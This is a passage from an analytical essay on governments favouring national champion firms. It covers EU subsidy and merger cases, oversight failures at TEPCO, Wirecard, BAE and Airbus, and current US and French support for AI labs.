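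An approved subsidy can still be a bad investment. In 2023 the Commission began to let governments match subsidies that a company could get outside Europe for making batteries and certain other clean technologies. Germany was the first to use this rule, for a factory planned by the Swedish battery maker Northvolt, which many politicians saw as Europe's answer to Asian producers. The Commission approved €902 million in January 2024, after judging that Northvolt would otherwise build in the United States and that the aid was no larger than the American offer. Fourteen months later Northvolt filed for bankruptcy in Sweden.

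The rules also appear not to cover the EIB's 2026 loan to Airbus, although the member states own the bank. They apply to support from member states, and a 2016 Commission notice excludes money that the EIB awards directly when national authorities have no say in its use.

### The Siemens-Alstom merger

Mergers can create a national champion without a subsidy. In September 2017, Germany's Siemens and France's Alstom agreed to combine their railway businesses. Both governments supported the plan as a response to CRRC, a Chinese state-owned company and the world's largest train maker.

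The European Commission may block a merger that would significantly reduce competition in Europe, and on 6 February 2019 it blocked the proposed merger of Siemens and Alstom. It expected the merger to raise prices for signalling systems, which keep trains a safe distance apart, and for trains that run at 300 kilometres an hour or more. The two companies were already among the strongest suppliers of both. They offered to sell some businesses, but the Commission thought the buyer would receive an unworkable mix of assets and would depend on the merged company.

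The disagreement was mainly about when Chinese competition would arrive. CRRC had not sold a very-high-speed train outside China or a signalling system in Europe, and the Commission did not expect it to enter those markets soon enough to hold down prices. The companies and their governments argued that Europe should prepare before the competitor appeared. A merger is hard to undo, which favours caution, but a regulator that considers only the next few years could miss a real threat.

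Two weeks later the French and German economy ministers, Bruno Le Maire and Peter Altmaier, published a manifesto for European industrial policy. They noted that only five of the world's forty largest companies were European. They wanted the Commission to give more weight to global and future competition, and suggested that national governments might be able to override its merger decisions in certain cases. German ministers have such a power at home and used it to approve the Ruhrgas merger. At EU level, it would let governments promoting a champion help decide whether competition law applied to it.

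The EU chose to act against foreign subsidies instead of adopting the override, and its regulation took effect in 2023. In February 2024 the Commission used it to investigate a CRRC bid for a Bulgarian train contract, and CRRC withdrew the next month. The regulation addresses part of the ministers' complaint without raising prices for European railways, as a merger might have, but it cannot help European firms win contracts outside Europe.

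Alstom still grew larger in 2021 by taking over the railway business of the Canadian company Bombardier, and it sold some factories and products to satisfy the Commission. By late 2023 it was short of cash, partly because of unprofitable contracts it had inherited, and in 2024 it had to raise €1 billion from shareholders. A merger with Siemens might have gone differently, but becoming larger does not necessarily make a company stronger.

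The ministers' other request, for a longer and more global view of competition, has had more success. In 2024 the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, asked her incoming competition commissioner, Teresa Ribera, to revise the merger guidelines, which date from 2004 and 2008. She wanted them to give more weight to innovation, resilience, security and the heavy investment that some industries need. The Commission opened a consultation in May 2025 and planned to publish a draft in spring 2026 and adopt the final text by the end of that year. New guidelines could make it easier for companies to argue that a merger would help them innovate. They cannot change the legal test or give ministers a veto, because both would require legislation.

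## Official inquiries into firms shielded from scrutiny

Lenient oversight, unlike aid contracts and merger decisions, leaves few records that a court can read, so outsiders usually learn the reasons for it only if a later inquiry or lawsuit opens the files. That happened with TEPCO, a Japanese electricity company; Wirecard, a German payments firm; and BAE Systems, a British arms maker. By contrast, prosecutors in three countries pursued Airbus to a settlement.

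The question in each case is whether the firm faced weaker inspection, disclosure requirements, investigation or prosecution than a comparable firm without state favour would have. Failed oversight alone does not prove that the firm was protected, because the overseers may have been incompetent, lacked legal powers or had a sound national security reason. Inquiries mostly follow disasters, so the cases can show how protection works but not how often it happens.

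### TEPCO and a regulator inside the ministry

On 11 March 2011 a tsunami flooded TEPCO's Fukushima Daiichi power station and knocked out its electricity supply. Three reactors melted down. Japan's parliament set up its own commission of inquiry under Kiyoshi Kurokawa, a physician, and gave it the power to demand documents. The commission interviewed more than 1,100 people and, in its July 2012 report, called the accident man-made.

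The Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency was responsible for inspecting the plant. It belonged to METI, MITI's successor, which also promoted nuclear power. According to the commission, the agency and TEPCO had both known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cut off all power. The agency also knew that TEPCO had done nothing about this, yet it gave the company no specific instructions.

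TEPCO also delayed work on earthquake safety. After Japan tightened its guidelines in 2006, operators had to check their old reactors against them. TEPCO was due to finish in 2009 but privately moved the date to 2016. When the earthquake came, it had done none of the required strengthening on the three reactors that later melted down.

The commission also found that in the early 1990s a government safety body had decided that plants need not prepare for a long loss of all power. Officials then asked the electricity companies to write the justification. The commission described the relationship as regulatory capture and explained that it suited both sides. Companies feared that new rules would force reactors to stand idle, and both they and the officials feared that admitting a weakness would help residents who were suing to close a plant.

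Kurokawa linked the nuclear industry's lack of scrutiny to its national standing. He wrote that Japan had embraced nuclear power for energy security after the oil shocks of the 1970s. He thought that the industry, backed by both government and business, had become "immune to scrutiny by civil society". This describes the industry more than TEPCO itself, since other nuclear operators had the same lenient regulator. TEPCO was also a regional monopoly, so it fits the definition of a national champion only loosely.

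In 2000 an engineer who had inspected TEPCO's reactors for General Electric told the ministry that the company had concealed damage. Officials took two years to make the matter public, and in the meantime they gave TEPCO information that identified him. The delay may have been mere inefficiency, but the disclosure is harder to excuse. TEPCO's leaders resigned in 2002 and the company had to shut all 17 of its reactors for checks, but nobody was prosecuted.

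Incompetence explains part of what went wrong in 2011. The agency's staff rotated through other ministry jobs and knew less about reactors than the companies did. The International House of Japan's *10 year Investigation Commission on the Fukushima Nuclear Accident* (2022) argues that the failures of crisis management cannot be blamed on the party then in power, because the same problems returned under its rival during the COVID-19 pandemic. The confusion of March 2011 is therefore weak evidence of favouritism towards TEPCO. The long postponements are better evidence, because officials knew about the risk and needed no special expertise to enforce a deadline.

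Prosecutors twice declined to charge TEPCO's former executives, but a panel of citizens, which can overrule prosecutors in Japan, forced three of them to stand trial. The courts acquitted them, and the last appeal failed in 2025. The judges doubted that the executives could have foreseen such a tsunami clearly enough to have a duty to stop the reactors. The acquittals do not contradict the commission, which asked who had neglected a known risk, not who was guilty of a crime. But the judges' doubt does leave open whether a stricter regulator would have prevented the accident. The state put 1 trillion yen into TEPCO in 2012 and took control of the company.

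### Separating the nuclear regulator from METI

In September 2012 Japan moved nuclear safety regulation to a new body, the Nuclear Regulation Authority. The government appoints its five commissioners with parliament's consent, and it comes under the environment ministry instead of METI. The law that created it restricted its staff from transferring back to ministries that promote nuclear power. Its 2013 standards apply to existing reactors as well as new ones, which ended the practice of leaving safety improvements to the operators.

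The new authority has been willing to keep reactors shut. Japan had 54 reactors before the accident, and none restarted under the new standards until August 2015. In 2024 the authority rejected an application for the first time, because it could not rule out an active fault under a reactor at Tsuruga. Its hardest case has been TEPCO, which it barred in 2021 from operating Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, the company's largest plant, after security failures that included an employee entering the control room with a colleague's identity card. The authority kept the ban in place until December 2023, even though the state owned most of TEPCO and needed the plant's earnings to help pay for Fukushima.

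Other events suggest that the separation is incomplete. In 2022 some of the authority's staff met METI officials informally several times to discuss letting reactors run longer, before the commissioners had taken up the question. In February 2023 the commissioners approved new rules for ageing reactors by four votes to one. A law passed that year let METI decide how long a reactor may operate, while the authority kept the power to judge whether it is safe.

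The authority also still depends on what companies tell it. In January 2026 the utility Chubu Electric admitted that it might have selected earthquake data improperly for its Hamaoka plant, and the authority suspended its review. The authority's reviewers had worked with the company's figures for years without noticing the problem. Its inquiries began with an outside tip, which this time a regulator followed up instead of exposing the person behind it.

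The change of ministry probably explains only part of the new strictness. The accident also turned many voters against nuclear power, local governors and courts held up restarts, and a reformed agency inside METI would probably have become stricter for a while too. The ban on TEPCO is better evidence for separation than the caution of the first years, because it came ten years after the accident, when the pressure had eased and governments again wanted reactors running.

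### Wirecard and BaFin

Wirecard processed card payments for online shops. In September 2018 it entered the DAX, the index of Germany's 30 leading listed companies, and for a time its market value exceeded Deutsche Bank's. Many German politicians and investors favoured it informally because they wanted a large technology company, but it received no launch aid or rescue loan. In June 2020 Wirecard announced that €1.9 billion it had claimed to hold in escrow accounts was missing, and filed for insolvency within days.

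On 30 January 2019 the Financial Times reported suspected forgery and false accounting at Wirecard's Singapore office. On 18 February BaFin, the financial regulator, banned new short sales of Wirecard shares for two months. Short sellers borrow shares and sell them, hoping to buy them back at a lower price, so they profit when a company's problems come to light. BaFin had never imposed such a ban for a single company. It justified the decision by citing the threat to market confidence and Wirecard's importance to the economy. In April it filed a criminal complaint against short sellers and two Financial Times journalists for suspected market manipulation. Prosecutors dropped the case against the journalists in September 2020, after Wirecard had collapsed.

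BaFin had some grounds for suspicion. Munich prosecutors had passed on Wirecard's claim that it was being blackmailed with the threat of more bad press, and short sellers do sometimes spread false rumours about a company. But BaFin had just as much reason to take the newspaper's documents seriously as it had to believe Wirecard's claim.

The European Commission asked the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which coordinates national regulators, to review how Germany had supervised Wirecard's accounts. At the time, a private panel, FREP, examined companies' accounts first. BaFin could request an examination, or take one over if it had substantial doubts about FREP's work. ESMA's *Fast Track Peer Review on the Application of the Guidelines* (2020) graded both bodies.

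| What ESMA assessed | FREP | BaFin |
|---|---|---|
| Staff and resources | Fully met | Fully met |
| Independence from government, companies and auditors | Fully met | Partially met |
| Choosing accounts to examine, 2015–18 | Partially met | Largely met |
| Choosing accounts to examine, 2019–20 | Fully met | Fully met |
| Conduct of examinations, 2015–18 | Partially met | Not applicable |
| Conduct of examinations, 2019–20 | Largely met | Largely met |

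Limited powers and ordinary disorganisation were part of the explanation, but a lack of staff was not. Both bodies had to report suspected crimes to prosecutors, but they thought they needed strong evidence first, and ESMA doubted that the two bodies had the powers to collect it from auditors and others. Confidentiality rules also kept them from sharing some of what they knew. BaFin's accounting team missed relevant press articles, even when Wirecard's share price had fallen sharply after them.

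ESMA found that BaFin had reported to the finance ministry often and in detail, sometimes before BaFin acted. ESMA thought this inappropriate because the ministry could have intervened whenever it disagreed, but saw no concrete evidence that the ministry had done so. Some members of BaFin's market abuse team had also traded in Wirecard securities, which gave them a personal stake in the share price.

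BaFin protected Wirecard from its critics faster than it tested their allegations, and this difference is more revealing than the grades. It banned short selling 19 days after the Financial Times article. It also soon asked FREP to examine Wirecard's accounts for the first half of 2018, which ESMA considered a suitable first step. But the most serious allegations in early 2019 concerned sales through partner companies abroad, and FREP and BaFin did not extend the examination to that business until October. Weak powers cannot explain the delay, because BaFin could have asked for the wider examination at any time. General incompetence should have delayed the short-selling ban too.

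That pattern points to bias, though not necessarily to national pride. German regulators distrusted short sellers in general, and BaFin might have treated another large company the same way. ESMA did not settle the matter because its review covered accounting and not short selling. It was also poorly placed to judge the ban because it had issued a favourable opinion on it in February 2019. Better Finance (2020), a European investors' association, regretted that the review had not covered BaFin's handling of the newspaper's warnings. Giegold (2020), then a member of the European Parliament for the German Greens, called the framework of such reviews narrow in *ESMA report on Wirecard reveals deficits at BaFin*.

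The Bundestag, the German parliament, went further with a committee of inquiry that questioned witnesses in public from late 2020. It heard that Chancellor Angela Merkel had raised Wirecard's plans to enter the Chinese market during a visit to Beijing in September 2019, after a former minister working as a lobbyist had contacted her office. Merkel testified that at the time she had no reason to expect serious irregularities. The governing parties put most of the blame on Wirecard's auditors, while three opposition parties wrote a dissenting report that also blamed supervisors and the desire for a German digital champion. The testimony is better evidence than either conclusion, because all these parties had something to gain a few months before an election in which Olaf Scholz, the finance minister responsible for BaFin, was a candidate for chancellor. It establishes that politicians promoted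 Wirecard after the warnings, but not that they told BaFin to spare it.

BaFin's president and his deputy lost their posts in early 2021. Parliament then abolished the two-level system, gave BaFin direct powers to investigate accounts and restricted share trading by its employees. BaFin still answers to the finance ministry.

### BAE Systems and the Saudi contracts

Outsiders know much more about the December 2006 decision to stop the BAE investigation than about most such decisions, because two campaign groups challenged it in court. Lord Justice Moses (2008) reconstructs the decision almost day by day in his judgment in *Corner House Research & Campaign Against Arms Trade*.

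In July 2004 the Serious Fraud Office (SFO), which investigates complex economic crime, began investigating possible bribery in Al-Yamamah, a long series of contracts to supply military aircraft to Saudi Arabia. In October 2005 it ordered BAE to disclose its payments to agents. BAE's lawyers asked the Attorney General, the government's chief law officer, to halt the investigation, arguing that it would harm relations with Saudi Arabia and that Britain would almost certainly lose its largest export contract in a decade, for the Typhoon fighter.

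This argument conflicted with Article 5 of the OECD's anti-bribery convention, under which national economic interest, relations with another state and the identity of the company must not influence an investigation. The Attorney General reminded ministers of this when he asked for their views. The Cabinet Secretary still cited the export contract and Saudi relations in reply, along with cooperation against terrorism. In January 2006 the Attorney General decided that the investigation should continue.

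In July the SFO was about to gain access to Swiss bank accounts. According to the facts the court relied on, Prince Bandar of Saudi Arabia then told the prime minister's chief of staff that his country would cancel the Typhoon contract and end intelligence cooperation unless the investigation stopped. The government did not dispute this account, but Bandar had no opportunity to answer it. The SFO's director, Robert Wardle, still resisted. In October his deputy wrote that the arguments contained nothing new.

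The pressure grew when the British ambassador to Saudi Arabia told Wardle that lives "on British streets" were at risk. Wardle and his team considered letting BAE plead guilty to limited charges, but when Prime Minister Tony Blair met the Attorney General on 11 December, it was said that even this would probably not appease the Saudi royal family. Three days earlier, Blair had written that his main concern was security, though he also mentioned the difficulty for the Typhoon negotiations. Wardle ended the investigation on 14 December and said he had given no weight to commercial interests.

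The sequence of events largely supports him. The commercial argument had already been made in full by January 2006, and it failed. Wardle gave way only after a specific threat to intelligence cooperation. The SFO also kept investigating BAE's business in other countries, which would have been odd if ministers had wanted to shield the company everywhere.

Yet BAE's standing still mattered. The aircraft sales and the intelligence cooperation were part of the same relationship between two governments, so investigating BAE offended the government that bought the aircraft. Few ordinary exporters have customers who can make such a threat. The threat posed a real danger to the public, and it also benefited BAE.

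Weak law was another possible reason to stop. BAE maintained that the Saudi state had approved its payments, and under the old bribery statutes a prosecutor would have had to prove that it had not. Dawn's *UK slammed over laws to curb bribery* (2008) reports the OECD's complaint that Britain had not successfully prosecuted any company for bribery in the ten years since it ratified the convention. The Attorney General doubted that the evidence against BAE was sufficient, but Wardle disagreed and did not give insufficient evidence as his reason for stopping.

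In April 2008 the High Court ruled the decision unlawful. It accepted that a prosecutor may consider danger to life, but found no evidence that anyone in government had tried to talk the Saudis out of the threat or told them that British courts would not tolerate it. The judges warned that giving in would encourage powerful people to make the next threat equally hard to resist, and the soft budget constraint poses the same problem.

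The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, unanimously reversed this in July. *Opinions of the Lords of Appeal* (Bingham, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2008) called the threat "ugly and obviously unwelcome" but held that Wardle could lawfully take it into account. Head of Legal, a law blog, quotes Lord Bingham's doubt that a responsible official could have decided otherwise. The two courts disagreed about how hard the state must resist a threat before it yields. Both relied on the government's assessment of the danger and could not check how serious it was. The campaigners at Transparency International could not check this either, though their *OECD report deplores UK anti-bribery record* (2008) called the security threats "barely credible".

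Saudi Arabia ordered 72 Typhoons in September 2007. By then the US Department of Justice had opened its own investigation, as Wardle's deputy had predicted it might. In 2010 BAE pleaded guilty in the United States to making false statements about its compliance with anti-bribery rules and paid $400 million. The American charges described payments connected with the Saudi contracts. In Britain, BAE admitted only to keeping inadequate accounts about a radar sold to Tanzania and paid £30 million, roughly an eighth of the American sum. Neither country convicted it of bribery. The SFO also promised not to prosecute BAE for earlier offences, including any the SFO had not discovered. The British judge who sentenced the company said this surprised him.

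### Airbus's settlement without a conviction

The OECD kept pressing Britain after 2006. In OECD (2007), its bribery group expressed serious concerns about the BAE decision and ordered a further examination. A year later it called for safeguards for the SFO's independence, The Independent reported. In 2010 Parliament passed a new Bribery Act, which made a company liable if someone acting for it paid a bribe, unless the company had adequate procedures to prevent this. Prosecutors no longer had to prove that senior managers knew about the bribe. The Act was the legal basis for the case against Airbus, so the change in the law is one reason Airbus fared differently from BAE.

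The investigation grew out of Airbus's applications for support from UK Export Finance, a government body that guarantees loans to foreign buyers. Applicants had to disclose the agents they used. In 2016 Airbus admitted that its disclosures had been inaccurate, and it then went to the Serious Fraud Office (SFO). Britain, France and Germany suspended loan guarantees for its aircraft. The SFO opened its investigation in July 2016, and French prosecutors joined in early 2017. According to the SFO's *Airbus Group*, the British charges were five counts of failing to prevent bribery, involving customers in Sri Lanka, Malaysia, Indonesia and two other places.

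On 31 January 2020 Airbus agreed to pay France, Britain and the United States a total of €3.6 billion. The Serious Fraud Office's *SFO enters into €991m Deferred Prosecution Agreement with Airbus* (2020) describes this as the world's largest bribery settlement. French prosecutors imposed the largest penalty, about €2.1 billion, although the French state owned about 11 per cent of Airbus at the time. Britain received €991 million and the United States the rest.

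None of this led to a conviction. In a deferred prosecution agreement, prosecutors file charges but suspend them while the company pays, cooperates and reforms. Airbus kept to its agreement, and the proceedings ended when the agreement expired, according to the Serious Fraud Office's *Discontinuance of proceedings on expiry of deferred prosecution agreement*. A conviction could have excluded the company from public contracts, which would have severely damaged its defence business.

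Some features of the settlement do look like protection. *Director of the Serious Fraud Office v Airbus SE* (Dame Victoria Sharp, 2020) records that the first hearing took place in private, three days before the public one. JD Supra's *Airbus Settlement* summarises the arguments for approval, including that a major British employer could carry on operating. The SFO charged no individual employees alongside the company, and it halved the penalty in return for Airbus's cooperation.

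That discount can weaken deterrence. In Britain Airbus gave up €586 million of profit and paid a penalty of €398 million, plus costs. If a company expected the same profit from bribery and paid these two sums only if prosecutors caught it, bribery would be profitable on average unless the chance of getting caught exceeded 586/984, or about 60 per cent. Without the discount the penalty would have been €796 million and the threshold about 42 per cent. The calculation leaves out the French and American penalties, lost business and damaged careers, which all make bribery less attractive. A large discount can also raise the chance of detection by giving companies a reason to come forward.

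The agreement British prosecutors offered Airbus was a concession also open to other firms, not just to national champions. Pons (2020), in *Gary Pons writes for Practical Law UK*, notes that Airbus's British payment exceeded those under all earlier agreements of this kind combined. In 2016 the SFO made such an agreement with Sarclad, a small Sheffield engineering firm, and kept the penalty low enough for it to survive. *Serious Fraud Office v Ultra Electronics Holdings*, a 2026 judgment, applies the test used for Airbus to another defence supplier: an agreement must serve the interests of justice, and its terms must be fair, reasonable and proportionate. The system may still favour large companies, because they have more jobs for a court to protect.

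The case of GPT, an Airbus subsidiary, provides a better test. QEB Hollis Whiteman's *SFO v Airbus (2020)* notes that the settlement did not cover GPT, which supplied communications equipment to the Saudi National Guard under a contract with Britain's defence ministry. The SFO began investigating GPT in 2012, four years before it began investigating Airbus, and then waited about two years for the Attorney General's consent to prosecute. GPT pleaded guilty to corruption in 2021 and paid about £30 million. In 2024 a jury acquitted two men who had argued that British officials knew about the payments and approved of them. Both cases involved the same prosecutor and parent company, so the slower progress against GPT probably had to do with the customer and the British government's part in the deal.

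### What let scrutiny through

Independence from the sponsoring ministry helped but was not enough. FREP was rated fully independent of the German government, yet it failed to examine Wirecard's accounts for 2015, 2016 and 2017. It had no powers suited to fraud, and it discounted press reports. Japan's new nuclear regulator is independent and can keep a plant closed, which forces a company to answer its questions. The SFO was independent and had strong powers in 2006, but its director relied on ministers and diplomats to judge how dangerous the threat was, and a prosecutor who cannot check a security claim can have little choice even with legal independence.

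Journalists uncovered the facts about Wirecard before any authority did because a lawyer in its Singapore office had given them documents and the Financial Times could afford to keep reporting for years under legal threat. The articles did not stop the fraud by themselves, because that also required someone with the power to demand bank records. In late 2019 they led Wirecard's board to commission a special audit from KPMG, which could not confirm most of the profits in question. The company's regular auditors then refused to approve its accounts.

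Courts were most useful for the documents they brought out, and parliamentary inquiries did the same for TEPCO and Wirecard, though all of this came too late to prevent the harm. The campaigners lost the BAE case, but without it the public might never have learned of the threat, which the government had not mentioned in its first replies to the lawsuit. The head of Germany's audit oversight body lost his job after he admitted, under questioning by the Bundestag committee, that he had traded Wirecard shares while his office was looking into the company's auditors.

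State support can also bring scrutiny, as it did for Airbus. A company that wants a state guarantee has to answer questions that its competitors can ignore, and officials can withhold the guarantee if the answers are false. This worked with Airbus because UK Export Finance required details of the company's agents and treated a false answer as a matter for prosecutors. Wirecard's political backers asked for nothing comparable before they recommended the company abroad.

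Foreign prosecutors were the strongest check on BAE, since a British minister could not stop their investigations. Fear of foreign enforcement also gave France a reason to investigate its own champions. In 2014 the American authorities fined Alstom $772 million for bribery that France had not punished. French politicians saw large penalties going to the United States, and in 2016 parliament created the kind of settlement that France later used with Airbus.

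This check also depends on politics in the foreign country. In February 2025 President Trump paused enforcement of the American law against bribing foreign officials. Enforcement could resume under guidelines issued in June, which require prosecutors to give weight to whether the bribery cost American companies business. That criterion covers a European champion that uses bribes to win orders over an American rival, but not an American company that does the same to a European one. Britain, France and Switzerland formed a joint anti-corruption task force in March 2025, so European champions may increasingly face prosecutors from one another's countries.

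## How governments support frontier AI labs today

Like Airbus, American AI companies can now seek public help with their export sales, in their case through a federal programme. Press reports have called the companies chosen for the programme national champions.

### The American export programme

On 23 July 2025, President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack* (2025), creating a programme meant to persuade foreign buyers to choose American technology over Chinese. The order's forms of support include loans, loan guarantees, equity investments, political risk insurance and feasibility studies. The power to buy equity belongs to an agency that invests in projects abroad. The agency could pay for part of a foreign data centre, but Congress did not design it to buy shares in an American lab.

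The Commerce Department accepted proposals from April to June 2026. Its call for proposals in the Federal Register (2026) required companies to apply as a consortium with an American leader and to offer a package with five layers: hardware and cloud services, data systems, AI models, security, and applications for a particular use such as healthcare.

One of the nationality criteria is that at least 51 per cent of the hardware's value should come from manufacturing in the United States. The rule is fairly loose, since applicants need only make reasonable efforts to show that they meet it, and officials can grant exceptions.

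Americans must also own at least 51 per cent of any company whose model is in the package. But a foreign developer's open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, qualifies if an American-owned company deploys and supports it and the developer has no ties to a "country of concern". That term currently means China, including Hong Kong and Macau, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Calls For Proposals For American AI Exports Program*. So an American package could apparently include an open-weight model from Mistral, the French lab.

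Applicants also had to name a target market and their foreign competitors there. Their case was stronger if American diplomacy could sway a buyer choosing between American and Chinese technology. This criterion takes some account of whether government help would make a difference, because sales the companies would have won anyway count for less.

By July the department had 78 applications, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps of the American AI Exports* (2026). On 16 November it designated the first 33 packages, as Stan (2026) reports in *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia*. By then the government had changed "AI" in the programme's name to "SI", for "Super Intelligence". Several companies lead more than one consortium, so the list has only 19 leaders, including Microsoft and IBM, according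 to The Free Press Journal's *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs Selected*.

A consortium can sell other companies' models, so the list of leaders does not show which labs benefit. Salesforce's package, for example, includes its own models and some from outside suppliers. From 30 November, companies could also apply for help with a single foreign deal without offering all five layers.

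### What designation gives

Under the American AI Exports Program, US diplomats offer the designated packages to foreign governments and companies from a "menu". The consortia also get introductions to foreign officials, faster export licence reviews and referrals to federal lenders. Under the call for proposals, designation does not guarantee financing, a licence, successful advocacy or a contract, although the program advertises "priority access to federal financing" on its website.

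A lender such as the Export-Import Bank will consider financing a consortium that is referred to it, but can still refuse. Unlike launch aid, designation by itself provides no funding. The Export-Import Bank launched an initiative called ExportAI on 21 May 2026, according to the law firm Pillsbury.

Faster licensing may be worth more than the referrals, because many more exports now need a licence. On the day of the designations, the Commerce Department also released new export controls, set out in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). They require a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, and restrict sales to foreign data centres that rent out large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies.

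Companies headquartered in the United States do not need the licence for those five countries if they meet reporting requirements. An American cloud company building a data centre in Malaysia can therefore avoid a delay that its local competitor faces. The licence's stated purpose is to stop chips and computing power from reaching China, and American companies may well be easier to monitor. But the exemption also gives them a commercial advantage without government spending, much as MITI's control over foreign payments once helped Japanese computer makers.

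The government can also demand something in return for licences. In August 2025 Nvidia and AMD, another American chip designer, agreed to give the government 15 per cent of their revenue from certain chips sold in China in exchange for permission to sell them.

The value of diplomatic help is hard to measure. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026) describes a November 2026 agreement that allows exports of American chips worth tens of billions of dollars. In October, the department's *Department of Commerce Shatters Records with $383 Billion in Advocacy Commercial Deals* (2026) credited official advocacy with $383 billion of deals across all industries since January 2025, more than five times the $73.4 billion in the comparable period under President Biden. Such totals greatly overstate what advocacy achieves because they count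 the whole value of each contract, even if the company would have won it without help.

### Where the label comes from

On 15 November, The Wall Street Journal reported, citing people familiar with the plans, that the administration would name more than two dozen companies "national champions", including Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. Stan (2026) summarises the report in *Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic to be AI ‘national champions’*.

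The Commerce Department apparently did not use the term when it announced the 33 packages the next day. The term does not appear in a detailed account by the Chinese technology site IT之家, *美国推动全栈 AI / SI 技术出海*, which mentions the Journal's list as a separate plan. But Hindustan Times' *Trump administration to name Nvidia, Microsoft among over two dozen AI* cites the export programme's website to describe the benefits of the designation, which implies that the list and the programme are the same plan. The Journal's list may have included members of the consortia as well as their leaders.

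The department has a similar-sounding official term, "National Champion Enterprise", that means almost the opposite. It refers to a foreign company that the department allows, in exceptional cases, to provide the models or most of the hardware in a package for that company's own country. Mistral could become one in a package for France, but OpenAI could not become one anywhere because it is a US company.

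The programme is only partly a national-champion policy in the usual sense. It favours American companies over foreign ones, but it does not choose one American lab over the others. Competing consortia can all win designation, and a company can belong to several. In this respect the programme is closer to MITI's support for several computer makers than to France's support for Bull. It still puts some American companies at a disadvantage, especially small developers that cannot easily find partners for all five layers.

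### Public shareholdings

The American government has gone further with Intel, the chip maker. In August 2025 it agreed to take just under 10 per cent of the company for $8.9 billion. The money came from grants that the government had awarded to Intel but not yet paid. The government took no board seat and agreed to vote with the board on most matters.

The agreement also cancelled the government's right to reclaim $2.2 billion of earlier grants or share in the profits from them. The government gained a stake in Intel for taxpayers but gave up some of the conditions it might have used to discipline the company. The Japanese government, by contrast, kept a veto at Rapidus.

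In 2026 the discussion moved on to public stakes in AI labs, and OpenAI reportedly proposed a stake of 5 per cent. A reported proposal is much weaker evidence of a policy than Intel's signed agreement, but the sum would be larger. Investors valued OpenAI at $852 billion in March 2026, so 5 per cent would have been worth about $43 billion, almost five times what the government paid for its Intel shares.

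Whether such a stake counts as support depends on its terms. If the government bought new shares, the lab would receive public money. If the lab gave the government shares for free, the public would gain at the expense of the other shareholders, more like a tax. Either way, the government would have a financial reason to protect the company. A safety rule that cut OpenAI's value by a tenth would reduce the value of the state's stake by more than $4 billion on paper. But a shareholding does not always prevent scrutiny, as the French penalty against Airbus showed.

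In November 2025 OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested that the government might guarantee the loans that pay for AI infrastructure, but she soon withdrew the remark. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, replied that there would be no federal bailout for AI. He reasoned that the country had at least five major labs, so others would replace one that failed.

Competition among labs makes a refusal to rescue one of them more believable than it would be for a single champion like Bull. But no large American lab has asked for a rescue, so nobody knows whether the government would hold to this position. Several labs could also get into financial trouble at once if investors lost confidence in the whole industry.

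### Pressure on the same companies

The government has also tried to punish a lab it was supposedly promoting. In July 2025 the Defense Department awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Anthropic did not allow the military to use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The department wanted to use the models for any lawful purpose, and in February 2026 it gave Anthropic a deadline to agree.

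Anthropic refused, and on 27 February Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, a power Congress created mainly to keep out suppliers through which an adversary might sabotage or spy on government systems. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department.

Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts because the government had relied on two laws. On 26 March Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco temporarily blocked the measures challenged in her court. She found that the government had probably violated Anthropic's right to free speech by punishing the company for its public criticism. On 8 April a federal appeals court in Washington declined to suspend the designation under the other law while it considered the case. Neither ruling was final, and together they left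 Anthropic only partly protected.

The dispute is almost the reverse of the BAE case. Britain had only one manufacturer of BAE's kind, while the Pentagon had three other labs under similar contracts, which made Anthropic easier to punish. The dispute suggests that having several suppliers can give officials more power over a company but does not ensure that they use it fairly. By November the same government reportedly planned to name Anthropic a national champion, so being on the list would not prove that a company had good relations with every department.

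In September 2026 an official at the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition and consumer protection law, confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and others. The investigation is evidence against the idea that the labs already enjoy general protection from scrutiny, though it does not show that any company broke the law.

Other measures would reduce oversight. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, arguing that companies could not work under fifty different sets of rules. His complaint is reasonable, but Congress had not passed a comprehensive federal law to replace the state laws. Any relief would benefit the whole industry rather than one favoured lab.

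### Public and private money

Unlike Airbus in its early years, the large American labs get most of their money from investors and customers.

| Money | Amount | Provider |
|---|---|---|
| Defence contracts, July 2025 | Up to $0.2 billion per lab | US government |
| Anthropic's funding round, February 2026 | $30 billion | Investors |
| OpenAI's funding round, completed in March 2026 | $122 billion | Investors |
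| AI tools and computing credits, October 2026 | $2.4 billion | Technology companies |

The last row shows support from companies to the state. *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission* (Wilkinson, 2026) reports that Nvidia, AMD, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others gave AI tools and compute credits to the Genesis Mission, a federal programme that uses AI for scientific research. Companies may hope for goodwill or future customers in return, so the contribution is not necessarily a gift.

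Customers also bring in more money than government contracts. By the end of 2025, OpenAI's revenue had reached an annual rate of more than $20 billion. Its defence contract would have been worth about 1 per cent of that, even if the department had spent the full value in one year.

The labs still depend on governments. They need export licences and permits for data centres and electricity, and they asked for more help while already raising record sums. In October 2025 OpenAI urged the US government to extend a 35 per cent tax credit for chip factories to AI data centres and servers. The labs' investors also include foreign state-owned funds such as Singapore's GIC, which co-led Anthropic's February funding round. The largest labs have spent more than they earn, so they could need public money if investors stopped funding them.

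### Mistral and the EU's AI Act

France has supported Mistral partly by trying to limit the rules it would face. Former researchers from Google DeepMind and Meta founded the lab in Paris in April 2023, while the EU was negotiating its AI Act. The European Parliament wanted binding duties for all developers of foundation models, the general-purpose models that other companies build products on. That November, France, Germany and Italy instead proposed "mandatory self-regulation", under which developers would follow codes of conduct, at first without penalties for breaking them.

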